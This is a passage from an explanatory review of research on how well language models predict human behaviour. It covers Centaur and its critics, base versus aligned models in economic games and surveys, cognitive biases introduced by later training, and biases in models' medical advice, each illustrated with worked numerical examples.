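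Removing the instructions also left 84 percent on average. When Oh and Gobet cut the instructions to a minimum and replaced what people saw and won with phrases such as "a shape" and "some points", the figure was −12 percent. With only the choices left, it was −26 percent. So past choices alone don't explain how these models work in general, although they explain much of it in the particular tasks that Xie and Zhu examined.

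The negative figures mean that the models did worse than guessing, which losing information alone should not cause. The odd wording probably confused them as well, in which case the test exaggerates how much they depend on the missing details. A second test avoids this problem. Oh and Gobet shuffled the order of earlier trials, which hardly changed the predictions when the trials were independent but did change them when each offer depended on the previous answer. A model that has learned something about the tasks should behave this way.

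### Predicting a choice and making one

A model can also score well even if it would behave nothing like a person when making its own choices. Suppose someone chooses slot machine A 55 times, notices that B now pays better, and chooses B 45 times. A program that always predicts a 95 percent chance of repeating the last choice gets an excellent score of about 0.08 on the 99 choices after the first. But the program ignores rewards. If it made the choices itself, it would switch machines at random about once every 20 turns.

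Binz and colleagues anticipated this objection and ran Centaur on its own previous choices in several tasks. In the horizon task, people choose between two slot machines with either one or six turns remaining. Trying the less familiar machine makes more sense when more turns remain. Centaur earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people, and explored about as much as they did. In the spaceship task, its runs also showed the range of learning strategies found among people.

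Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, got a different result on the horizon task. They looked at how often Centaur chose the better machine on each turn. People choose it more often as the turns run out, and their choices depend on how many turns they expect to have. Centaur didn't properly reproduce either pattern. Centaur and people can earn similar total rewards while choosing differently from turn to turn, which may explain part of the disagreement, but not why one team found human-like exploration and the other didn't.

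Namazova and colleagues also tried a task in which the better of two machines became the worse one after 50 turns. Some runs of Centaur never switched. The chatbot version of the original Llama predicted choices less well than Centaur but adapted more convincingly when it made its own choices. The comparison data for this task came from a simple simulated learner rather than people, though people do switch after such a change. On a card-sorting test outside Psych-101, where the rule changes without warning, Centaur made far more errors than people, and a specialised model did better than Centaur at both predicting choices and playing.

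This matters for one of the main uses Binz and colleagues propose, trying out an experiment on Centaur before paying people to take part. A new experiment has no human choices to put in the prompt, so Centaur has to generate every choice itself.

### 256 digits in memory

Psych-101 includes tests of how many digits people can repeat, and Centaur predicts people's accuracy better than the specialised model does. But when Bowers and colleagues (2025) made the lists longer, Centaur sometimes repeated 256 digits perfectly. People commonly manage about seven, according to *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (O'Grady, 2025). Centaur could also respond accurately in one millisecond when the prompt asked it to.

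Both results are easy to explain. As in Hou and colleagues' digit-span test, the whole list stays in the model's input, and a response time is just another number in the text. No training document shows a person failing to recall 256 digits, because nobody would run that experiment. The tests contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that Centaur can simulate behaviour in any experiment that can be expressed in natural language, but they don't undermine its predictions for lists of ordinary length.

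Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, argue that Centaur lacks even the most basic limits of human cognition. They add that human-like results on these tests would have shown little, because a model can predict behavior successfully without explaining it.

### What prediction leaves unexplained

*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) develops that argument. A theory of memory proposes parts and processes, and so rules some things out. For example, no serious theory allows memories that become easier to recall the longer they go unused. Centaur's method does not rule out such memories, because a model trained on data from creatures that had them would presumably learn to predict those creatures too. Orr and colleagues call Centaur "not even wrong" because, if its predictions had failed, that would not have refuted any particular idea about the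 mind.

One of Binz and colleagues' tests shows that Centaur doesn't predict just any behaviour. It predicted human moves in economic games with 64 percent accuracy, but its accuracy was only 35 percent for an artificial player with matching statistics. This doesn't answer the objection, because Centaur had been trained on people and the objection is about what the same method could have learned from other data.

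Orr and colleagues are less convincing when they say that Centaur's performance is unsurprising because it has 7,000 times as many weights as Psych-101 has choices. Training changed only the added weights, or about ten per choice. That is still a lot, but a model that had only memorised its data would fail on new participants, and Centaur doesn't. Their objection to the comparison with people is stronger, because many of the original experiments used pictures, timing and real buttons, while Centaur reads text versions. Nobody has given people those text versions, so nobody knows whether they would respond to them in the same way.

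Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object to inferring a similar mechanism from similar behaviour. Knowing how an aeroplane flies, for example, doesn't explain how birds fly. To test whether a good fit requires special training, they gave other language models information about the spaceship task without training them on it. Some fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did.

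Da Pelo and colleagues report much the same for brain activity. Binz and colleagues had used the numbers inside Centaur to predict brain scans of 94 people doing versions of this task, and these predictions were more accurate than those made with Llama. Da Pelo and colleagues found high agreement between brain activity and models that had not been trained to choose as people do. Activity in both a model and a brain can reflect which planet gave a reward, and that alone would make the two correlate. Centaur's fit on this task is therefore poor evidence that it works the way people do, though these results don't show that it works differently.

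The published paper makes fairly cautious claims about theory. Orr and colleagues note that Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition in their 2024 preprint, *Centaur*, but toned this down for publication. The final version calls the approach "a promising research direction" and leaves turning the model into a unified theory as the next step. They kept the broad claim about any experiment in natural language, which appears in both abstracts. They also acknowledge that their data come mostly from Western, educated populations and from experiments on learning and decision-making. Binz has said that other researchers need to validate the model, and that this is "probably the worst version" there will ever be, as Whalen reports in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*.

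### Using Centaur to find a theory

Researchers can use a model that explains nothing to find where an explanation falls short. Binz and colleagues demonstrated this with an experiment in which people chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. They first asked DeepSeek-R1 to describe what the participants were doing. It suggested that people pick the product with more good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties.

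The researchers turned this into a formula and compared it with Centaur on a measure that penalises errors and extra settings, so lower scores are better. The formula scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5. They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula didn't. In all of these, people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. So the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of two scores, one that counts all experts equally and one that strongly favours the most reliable. The new formula, which anyone can read, scored 71.7, as good as Centaur.

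Suppose only the best expert likes product A and only the two least reliable like B. Counting gives A 1 point and B 2. The other score gives each expert half the weight of the next better one, so A gets 1 and B gets 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. If both scores matter equally, A averages 1 and B about 1.19, so the formula predicts a fairly close split, whereas the strict rule predicted B.

Binz and colleagues take this as evidence that people combine two rules of thumb instead of adding up weighted ratings. But averaging the scores is the same as adding up ratings with weights of 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625. The original study's weighted sum, which fitted worse, used weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. People might be mixing two rules or simply using different weights from those in the original study. Centaur was useful for finding the missing pattern, but both descriptions give identical choices, so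 we need evidence other than good prediction to decide between them.

Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) later automated the procedure in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, using a reasoning model to propose the revisions. Oh and Gobet recommend the same use for their own models, which can estimate how much of people's behaviour in an experiment is predictable. Model size hardly matters for this, since a model of 0.6 billion weights, given enough added weights, matched their reproduction of Centaur on new participants.

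They trust such estimates only for the kinds of experiment in the training data. On 18 other experiments, only three of their fourteen trained models beat an ordinary base model with 14 billion weights. Those experiments come from a larger collection that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*.

### Predicting how programmers read code

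Centaur itself has done better on at least one distant subject. Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, tested it on nine studies of how programmers understand code. Participants had to say, for instance, what a short program would print or how readable it was. Some programs contained small patterns known to mislead people, so a model that always worked out the right output would predict participants' answers badly.

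Centaur predicted the programmers' answers better than Llama did, although Psych-101 contains nothing so complex. When Lehmen and colleagues removed parts of the prompt, they found that Centaur depended less than Llama on participants' earlier answers and benefited more from information about the task. This is some of the best evidence against the shortcut objection, because it comes from tests of Centaur itself rather than a smaller related model. But the comparison is with Llama, and other models might predict programmers better without any training on human choices.

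### What a cognitive model has to match

Matching people's average choices is the easiest requirement for a model to meet, and it can hide most other differences between the model and people. The same average can come from people who each waver between options or from people who each choose consistently but disagree with one another, and a psychologist would explain these two cases quite differently.

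Centaur can adapt to a person within one experiment, but Psych-101 doesn't track people across experiments, so a model trained on it can't learn whether people who avoid risky gambles also behave differently in a game about sharing money. For *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected 261,551 decisions from 591 people who each did several tasks, and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their behaviour in another. When predicting choices about risk and delay from a different type of task, the model scored 0.720 (lower is better), against 0.802 for Centaur. An ordinary model without this training scored 0.735, so knowing how someone behaves in other tasks seems to help only a little.

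A cognitive model should also make the same errors as people, not just the same number of errors. Suppose 90 percent of people answer a five-option question correctly and the other 10 percent all choose the same tempting wrong answer. A model that predicts this exactly scores 0.33 (lower is better). One that spreads the 10 percent evenly over the four wrong answers scores 0.46, even though it has the error rate right. The log-likelihood reflects the difference, but averaging over a million choices can hide it. Bowers and colleagues therefore want tests of particular effects that matter to psychological theory. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) move in this direction in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* with Chiron, a model trained on individual decisions and on how answers are distributed across a population. They report 82 to 94 percent less error in estimating the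 size of effects in social science experiments.

Accurate prediction is enough for someone who only wants to forecast behaviour, but a model of human thinking also has to match the process behind it. Researchers can test this by changing something that should affect the process and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as people's does. Centaur failed a test that lengthened a list of digits, and it passed only some runs of a test that reversed which slot machine pays. For now, it predicts behaviour in familiar experiments well but is not a model of the mind.

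## Base and aligned models as predictors of real choices

Centaur learned to predict people from a record of ten million choices. Most researchers who use a language model in place of people use an ordinary chatbot, which is an aligned model, rather than training one specially. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Eilam Shapira, Moshe Tennenholtz and Roi Reichart tested whether the training that turns a base model into an aligned one makes it better or worse at predicting what people do.

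### Four games and 120 pairs of models

Researchers compared 120 pairs of models, each a base model and an aligned model from the same organisation, on how well they predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of game. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that loses value each round. In the persuasion game, a seller makes a claim about a product that may be good or bad, and a buyer decides whether to pay, 20 times in a row. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller exchange price offers, and either can turn to another partner instead. The fourth kind consists of ten-round versions of two classic games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The people played against language models, though nobody had told them so for certain.

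For each decision, Shapira and colleagues gave the model the rules and the game so far, ending with an unfinished line that lacked only the decision. As in Valencia-Clavijo's anchoring test, they used the model's probabilities for the possible answers instead of a written reply, and rescaled them to add up to one. If a model gives 0.54 to "accept" and 0.36 to "reject", with the other 0.10 spread over irrelevant words, its predicted probability of acceptance is

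0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.60

They correlated these predictions with people's decisions, counting an acceptance as 1 and a refusal as 0. The model with the higher correlation won the comparison. They left out a pair if either model put less than 80 percent of its probability on the possible decisions, or if neither model's correlation reached 0.3.

Base models predicted people's choices better than aligned models in 213 comparisons, and aligned models did better in 22. Base models led by 75 to 4 in bargaining, 32 to 4 in persuasion, 25 to 1 in negotiation and 81 to 13 in the repeated classic games. Without the filters, they still led, but by a smaller ratio of 380 to 100. The comparisons aren't independent, because 32 of the 120 model pairs come from the Qwen family, but base models also did better in the other large families, including in all 17 comparisons for Llama. Still, the correlation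 between base models' predictions and the real choices seldom passed 0.5.

Base models kept their advantage when both models in a pair read the same prompt format. They won 5.0 to 1 on plain text and 5.3 to 1 on the chat format, which aligned models, unlike base models, normally read and which uses special markers to separate the user's turn from the model's. Base models also won 959 of 1,003 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation across ten wordings of the instructions, including one that asked for a prediction of what a participant had decided and one that described a selfish player.

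*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for predicting how groups of people answer questions, found that aligned models do much better when they state percentages than when researchers read their token probabilities. Shapira and colleagues used only token probabilities, so some of the aligned models' disadvantage may come from the method. Testing stated percentages as well would have been a useful control. It would be surprising if the method explained a score of 213 to 22, but nobody has checked.

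### Where aligned models did better

Aligned models beat base models 57 to 14 at predicting people's choices in 2,416 games played only once, and 62 to 28 on 1,001 choices between two lotteries. They also led in the first round of repeated games, by 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion, though of these three leads only the one in bargaining is too large to put down to chance. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4 in bargaining and 56 to 1 in negotiation.

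Shapira and colleagues attribute this to alignment making models normative. Human raters reward answers they approve of, such as cooperative and fair ones. In a simple game played once, most people may behave roughly as a textbook recommends, so a model that leans towards approved behaviour predicts them well. Over many rounds, people retaliate, bluff and hold grudges, and the aligned model underestimates how often they do.

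They support this with a formula for the standard way of training on human feedback. Ideally, the trained model's probability for an answer is proportional to

base probability × e^(r ÷ β)

where r is the reward for the answer and β sets how closely the training keeps the model to its original behaviour. Suppose a base model gives cooperation a probability of 60 percent and retaliation 40 percent, and the reward for cooperation is higher by 2β. Training then multiplies the odds of cooperation by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability to 92 percent. If 40 percent of people really do retaliate, the base model was right and the aligned model is badly wrong.

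### Testing the explanation

A shift like this can't fully explain the results. If training favoured acceptance equally in every case, all the predictions would rise but stay in the same order, so a clearly positive correlation with people's choices would be unlikely to turn negative. Yet for Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation in bargaining fell from 0.39 in the base model to −0.27 in the aligned one. The aligned model tended to give acceptance a higher probability in cases where people more often refused, so training must have changed which offers the model predicts people will accept. The formula allows for this if the reward varies from case to case, but then the explanation depends on what raters would approve of in each case, which Shapira and colleagues didn't measure.

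The result for games that people play once also has a problem. The paper counts a pair of models only if at least one of them has a correlation with human choices of 0.3 or more. It lists the correlations for every pair, and in these games none is higher than 0.16. No pair should have counted, but the paper reports 71, with a score of 57 to 14. Perhaps the list contains an error, or the calculation behind it differs from the one behind the win counts. Until someone clears this up, the score is weak evidence.

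The lottery correlations are much higher, often above 0.6, but the aligned models' lead doesn't extend to Qwen. In the listed results, the base model did better in 21 of the 32 Qwen pairs and the aligned model in 8, while 3 pairs tied to two decimal places. Qwen's base models were already good at this task, with correlations of up to 0.81, whereas many of the base models that did worse than their aligned versions had hardly predicted the choices at all. Gemma 7B's correlation, for example, rose from 0.12 to 0.61 with alignment. Such gains seem to come more from learning to follow the question than from moving towards the norm.

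Another explanation is that base models are better at continuing a record of someone's behaviour. There is no record in the first round, in a single game or in a lottery, so a model has to rely on its understanding of the instructions, which alignment improves. After a few rounds, the record matters more. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* fits this explanation. It uses Psych-201, a collection of nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people, and gives the model the transcript of each person's session. Base models predicted the responses better in nearly every comparison and in every kind of experiment, including many with no opponent to retaliate against. But the differences were small, averaging about a tenth of a standard deviation for models trained on instructions.

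The two explanations lead to different predictions for a repeated task in which people do follow the norm. If alignment makes models normative, aligned models should predict people's choices better in that task, but if base models are better at using a record of earlier rounds, base models should. Both effects could be real, and the available results don't separate them.

### Predicting gambles

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested how well five aligned models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, predict people's choices between two gambles. They asked the models what a participant would choose in 9,831 problems, each of which at least 15 people had answered. They compared the predictions with people's choices and with the rule of always taking the gamble that pays more on average.

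People's choices correlated with the rule at 0.48. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated with the rule at 0.94 but with people's choices at only 0.61. The results were similar when the models made the choices themselves. Some of the people who broke the rule were probably being cautious, but a model that predicts people's choices should account for their caution.

These results also count against Shapira and colleagues' suggestion that aligned models do well on lotteries because people stay close to the norm. A correlation of 0.48 isn't very close, although the two studies used different sets of gambles.

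Having Llama 3 70B write out its reasoning raised the correlation between its predictions and people's choices from 0.53 to 0.62, but also raised the average squared error from 0.114 to 0.163. The reasoned answers hardly varied between runs, so Liu and colleagues took a single one for each problem, which made every prediction either 0 or 100 percent. If 70 percent of people choose a gamble, predicting 100 percent gives a squared error of 0.3², or 0.09, while an uninformative prediction of 50 percent gives only 0.04. Reasoning is therefore useful for predicting which gamble most people prefer, but it may make estimates of how many prefer it less accurate.

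Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose. These predictions were less rational than its predictions about people, and closer to what people actually chose.

### Like people, or like what people expect of others

The same models did very well at inferring preferences from choices. If someone takes a single sweet, X, and leaves a bag containing A and B, this suggests a stronger liking for X than if they had left only A. In an earlier experiment by Jern and colleagues, people ranked 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for X. Liu and colleagues gave models the same choices two at a time and combined the answers into a ranking.

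Bayes' rule gives a standard for these judgements. Suppose X is equally likely to be worth 0 or 2 to the person, and A and B are each worth 1. A common model of slightly noisy choice says that people pick each option with a probability proportional to e raised to its total value. Someone would then take X over A and B together 12 percent of the time if X is worth 0 to them, and 50 percent of the time if it is worth 2. After seeing this choice, the probability that X is worth 2 is

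0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.12) ≈ 0.81

If the person had left only A, the same calculation would give 0.73.

People's rankings correlated at 0.98 with rankings from this kind of calculation. So people who often break the rule in their own gambles still interpret other people's choices as if they were almost perfectly rational. GPT-4o's rankings, with reasoning, correlated at 0.97 with people's. In a harder version, where the items were electric shocks, people's rankings strayed further from the calculation. GPT-4o's rankings correlated more strongly with people's (0.87) than with those of the best rational model (0.74).

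A "human-like" model can therefore be one that behaves as people do or one that behaves as people expect others to. GPT-4o matched people's interpretations much better than their behaviour. Someone who watches a chatbot take the better gamble every time may find this human because they would expect it of a sensible person. So asking raters whether a model seems human is a poor test of whether it can stand in for people in an experiment.

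Liu and colleagues suggest training separate models for the two purposes. They suspect that training on raters' preferences teaches a model what people expect, while training on answers that people wrote teaches it more about how people behave, but they didn't test this. They also didn't ask people to predict choices in the gambles, so they don't know whether people would have made the same mistakes as GPT-4o. They cite earlier work in which people predicted that others would be closer to neutral about risk than they were, an error in the same direction as GPT-4o's.

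### What later training does to biases

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that later training often strengthened models' biases, which suggests that it does not simply make them more rational. One of the paper's tests was for the certainty effect, an extra preference for sure outcomes. The model first chooses between a 20 percent chance of $4,000 and a 25 percent chance of $3,000, then between an 80 percent chance of $4,000 and a sure $3,000. The second pair is the first with both probabilities multiplied by four. Under expected utility theory, anyone who prefers the $4,000 gamble in the first pair must therefore prefer it in the second, but many people switch to the sure $3,000.

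They also tested for belief bias, which is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, "All diamonds are gems; some gems are transparent; so some diamonds are transparent" is invalid, because the transparent gems might all be something other than diamonds. The flaw is easier to see when nonsense words replace "diamonds" and "gems".

The bias score is the share of answers that pick a target option in the version designed to cause the bias, minus the share in the neutral version. A model that picks the target 90 percent of the time in the biasing version and 70 percent of the time in the neutral version scores 0.20.

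| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, base | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5, trained on instructions | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5, also trained on human feedback | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5, base | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| T5, trained on instructions | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
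| Mistral 7B, trained on instructions | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Every score in the table went up with later training, though the rise in T5's certainty effect could be due to chance. A third test measured the decoy effect, in which adding a clearly worse product makes buyers more likely to choose the one it resembles. The results were mixed, partly because the base version of GPT-3 almost always picked whichever option came last.

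Because of that habit, a base model's score of zero may not reflect good judgement. Among the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, those that judged arguments more accurately were also more biased by believable conclusions. Hagendorff and colleagues similarly found that models had to be able to follow a puzzle before they would give its tempting wrong answer. GPT-4, however, judged 84 percent of the arguments correctly and had lower belief-bias scores than GPT-3.5.

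Later training could create these biases or bring out tendencies that were already there. To find out which, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, trained each of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on its own instruction data and on the other's. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which change details like the order of the examples, then measured 32 biases in every resulting model.

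A model's 32 scores form a profile, and the distance between two profiles measures how much the models differ. Models from the same base were 1.18 apart on average, compared with 1.33 for models from different bases. Models with the same instruction data were 1.24 apart, compared with 1.28 for models with different data. The base therefore mattered more than the instruction data, and the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained.

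Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from the first stage of training, but their evidence supports a weaker claim. Models from the same base were only about 11 percent closer together in their biases than models from different bases, and much of the variation followed neither the base nor the instruction data. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, so their differences in bias may not come from the text they learned from. And because the experiment compares two sets of instruction data but has no comparison without instruction training, the distances wouldn't show an effect that both sets share, even a large one.

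Further training of a base model can change a bias a great deal, in a direction that depends partly on the model. For valid arguments, the developers' own instruction training moved T5's belief-bias score from −0.03 to 0.50, but OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32. It is therefore unsafe to generalise from any one model family, including the Llama models in which Cheung and colleagues found that chatbot training introduced a bias towards inaction.

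Later training can strengthen human biases in a model and still make it worse at predicting people, because the biases can become more extreme than people's. Suppose that 40 percent of people choose the $3,000 option in the first pair of gambles and 70 percent choose it in the second. A model that never chooses it in the first pair and always chooses it in the second has a bias score of 1.00, compared with 0.30 for people. Its predictions are off by 40 percentage points for the first pair and 30 for the second.

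### Simulated survey respondents

Researchers increasingly use aligned models as stand-ins for survey respondents. They describe a person in the prompt, ask the survey question, and repeat this for a whole population. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces the idea to Argyle and colleagues, who used it to reproduce broad patterns in American political surveys. It also cites later work by Bisbee and colleagues in which such answers misrepresented the variation within the population and its subgroups.

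Hu and colleagues measured how well 45 models predict the spread of answers in 20 collections of surveys and experiments. Their score is roughly

100 × (1 − model's error ÷ error of an even split)

where the error is the share of answers that the prediction puts in the wrong place. Suppose 70 percent of people say yes. An even split misplaces 20 percent of the answers, so a model that predicts 60 percent misplaces 10 percent and scores 50. A model that predicts 100 percent has the right majority but misplaces 30 percent of the answers, so it scores −50. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and giving it room to reason lowered this slightly to 39.5.

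Across 13 pairs of models, alignment improved the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as people disagreed more, and alignment made the predictions worse once disagreement passed the equivalent of a split of about 76 to 24 on a question with two answers.

In a statistical breakdown, Hu and colleagues attribute a loss of 1.74 points to the narrower spread of the aligned models' predictions and a gain of 6.46 points to everything else, which probably reflects better understanding of the task. But they read the base models' predictions from token probabilities and had the aligned models state percentages, so the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of how the predictions were obtained.

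A researcher who wants individual respondents needs a model that can produce one answer at a time in the right proportions, not just state the percentages. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested this with three pairs of base and aligned models. The aligned models misplaced a larger share of answers than their base versions, by 15 percentage points for Llama, 26 for Mistral and 34 for Qwen. In OLMo 2, another model family, the error grew at every stage of training after the base model. The base models weren't reliable either, and all of them failed when there were five options.

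The loss of variation can mislead a researcher even when the average is right. Suppose people's answers on a 10-point scale have a standard deviation of 2, and simulated answers have the same average but a standard deviation of 1. The number of people a survey needs for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so a researcher who plans the survey from the simulation would recruit only a quarter of the people they need.

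Raising the temperature makes a model's answers more varied, but not necessarily in the way real people's answers vary. Real people's answers to one question partly predict their answers to another, as with views on taxes and welfare, but only partly. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) describes several studies in which simulated people were too consistent from one question to the next. In one of these, a standard statistical method without any language model did as well as the best simulated respondents. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) treats the problem as over-determination, meaning that the description in the prompt determines too much of the answer.

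More detailed personas don't reliably improve predictions. In the Psych-201 study, adding facts such as a participant's age, education and nationality made almost no difference to how well models predicted that person's responses. In *SimBench*, models did worse at predicting particular groups than the general population, though Hu and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions on which groups differ. The drop was largest, at 9.9 points, for groups defined by how religious they were. GPT-5 also stayed far more coherent than the people its personas described.

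A researcher could use a base model instead, but companies seldom release the base versions of their strongest models. All the pairs that Shapira and colleagues tested have downloadable weights. The problem may also be growing. In the Psych-201 study, the gap between base and instruction-trained versions of Qwen widened from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, though the base models kept improving.

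Models predict people better when they are trained on human answers. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, trained models on 3,362 survey questions and the spread of answers in different groups. This reduced the distance between predicted and real answers by up to 46 percent, and the improvement carried over to new surveys and groups. Training Centaur on individual choices also improved its predictions on new tasks in Psych-201. So later training doesn't have to make a model worse at predicting people, as long as it rewards matching what they say and do.

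This still may not give the simulated individuals realistic combinations of opinions. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* cites work by Moon and colleagues in which neither personas nor further training reproduced the correlations between answers in the World Values Survey. Interviews seem to capture individuals better. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) describes a project that based each simulated person on a two-hour interview with a real one. The simulations matched people's survey answers 85 percent as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. This accuracy is impressive, but a researcher who interviews every participant could also ask them the survey questions directly.

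## Biases in medical and legal advice

A model that gives medical or legal advice, unlike one that simulates a survey respondent, should judge better than the person asking. An error in its advice is a fault even if most people would make the same error. The harm depends on whether the person follows the advice and how well they would have judged without it.

### Ten biases in GPT-4's medical advice

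Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, tested GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, both now long out of date, for ten biases that affect doctors. For each bias they wrote two versions of a short medical case, which differed only in a detail meant to trigger it. The models answered as 500 imaginary clinicians with different specialties, experience, gender and location. GPT-4 showed nine of the ten biases, according to Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*. These are four of the results:

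| What GPT-4 did | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended lung cancer surgery | 75% (survival figures) | 12% (death figures) |
| Listed a blood clot in the lung as a possible cause | 100% (coughing up blood came first) | 26% (history of lung disease came first) |
| Judged the treatment inappropriate | 85% (patient did badly) | 0% (patient did well) |
| Allowed for false positives in a screening test | 94% (common disease) | 93% (rare disease) |

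The third row shows hindsight bias. A doctor can use only what is known at the time, so the outcome shouldn't change the verdict on the decision. If the case leaves out some details, a bad outcome may be slight evidence that the doctor missed something, but hardly enough to justify going from never faulting the decision to nearly always faulting it. A lawyer who asks a model whether a doctor was negligent is asking much the same question.

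The framing effect on surgery was 63 percentage points, compared with 34 in earlier studies of physicians. The larger effect doesn't necessarily mean the wording influenced GPT-4 more strongly, because doctors differ in how much risk they accept, and making surgery sound more dangerous changes only some of their minds. As with GPT-5's personas, the clinicians' characteristics made no significant difference, so these were in effect 500 runs of one model. If GPT-4 was close to undecided, even a slight influence from the wording could have changed most of its answers, though patients would still have received opposite advice about the same operation.

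Gemini had different biases. It showed no framing effect on the surgery question, and it became less likely to order a test when the case included pressure to order it. A hospital therefore couldn't have predicted one model's faults from the other's results.

### What a positive test means

GPT-4 did avoid base-rate neglect, which clinicians often don't. Suppose 1 percent of people have a disease. A test detects 90 percent of cases but also gives a positive result for 10 percent of healthy people. Out of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and 9 of them test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, 99 also test positive. The chance that someone with a positive result has the disease is therefore

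9 ÷ (9 + 99) ≈ 8.3%

Someone who ignores the base rate might say 90 percent. Each positive result multiplies the odds by 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9, so a second independent positive test would raise the 8.3 percent to 45 percent.

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) compared how models and 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test in five cases. The clinicians' estimates varied far more than those of GPT-4 or o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model. In a case of reduced blood flow to the heart, o1-preview's estimates after the test were much more accurate than those of GPT-4 or the clinicians.

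This fits the contrast between beliefs and preferences in models' answers about money. A model can calculate how likely disease is after a positive test, but no formula determines whether a treatment was "inappropriate", and GPT-4's judgment of that depended almost entirely on the outcome.

### Reasoning models and leading questions

Reasoning has reduced some of these biases, though not always in a useful way. *Artificial intelligence chain-of-thought reasoning in nuanced medical scenarios* tested models from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google on ten scenarios and compared their answers with those of 2,507 physicians. One model avoided six of the ten biases but gave very inflexible answers. The study measured this with Shannon entropy:

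−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the different answers. The entropy is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it gives two answers equally often. A model that recommends surgery every time has an entropy of 0 and can't show a framing effect, whether or not surgery is a good idea.

Giving the same answer isn't a fault when the facts are the same. To find out whether the model is rigid or consistent, researchers would have to change something that should matter, such as the patient's age or wishes. Either way, four biases persisted across the models, including hindsight bias and the post hoc fallacy, the assumption that one event caused another because it came first.

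Users can also mislead a model by suggesting an answer. *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* introduced BiasMedQA, a benchmark that adds biasing sentences to medical exam questions. In 2024 these sentences lowered models' accuracy by 10 to 26 percent. *LLM Reasoning Does Not Protect Against Clinical Cognitive Biases* later tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B on BiasMedQA, with and without reasoning, and found that reasoning did not protect them against these biases.

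A test by the radiologist Nicholas Dietrich and colleagues, which RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* describes, found larger effects. Five reasoning models and five others answered 400 radiology questions, half of them with images. These are the average scores:

| Added to the question | Text only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 59.5% |
| A confident, expert-sounding statement | 63.7% | 14.6% |
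| A hint that the more sophisticated answer is better | 74.7% | 15.1% |
| A striking but misleading fact | 80.4% | 19.9% |

Each question had four possible answers, so guessing would score 25 percent. The models scored below that on the image questions, which means the hints were steering them towards wrong answers, not just confusing them. On these questions, the hints lowered accuracy most in models without reasoning. Telling the models to look for misleading cues raised the image scores by 15.8 points, and showing them an example of the mistake raised the scores by 24.9, but neither restored the original accuracy.

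The test makes deferring to experts look worse than it is, because the confident expert was wrong. Suppose a model is right 60 percent of the time and a consultant 90 percent. Always agreeing with the consultant would raise the model's accuracy to 90 percent, but the model would fail every question in a test where the consultant is always wrong. A fair test would also include experts who are right. Even so, a model that only repeats the first opinion is no use to a radiologist who wants a second one.

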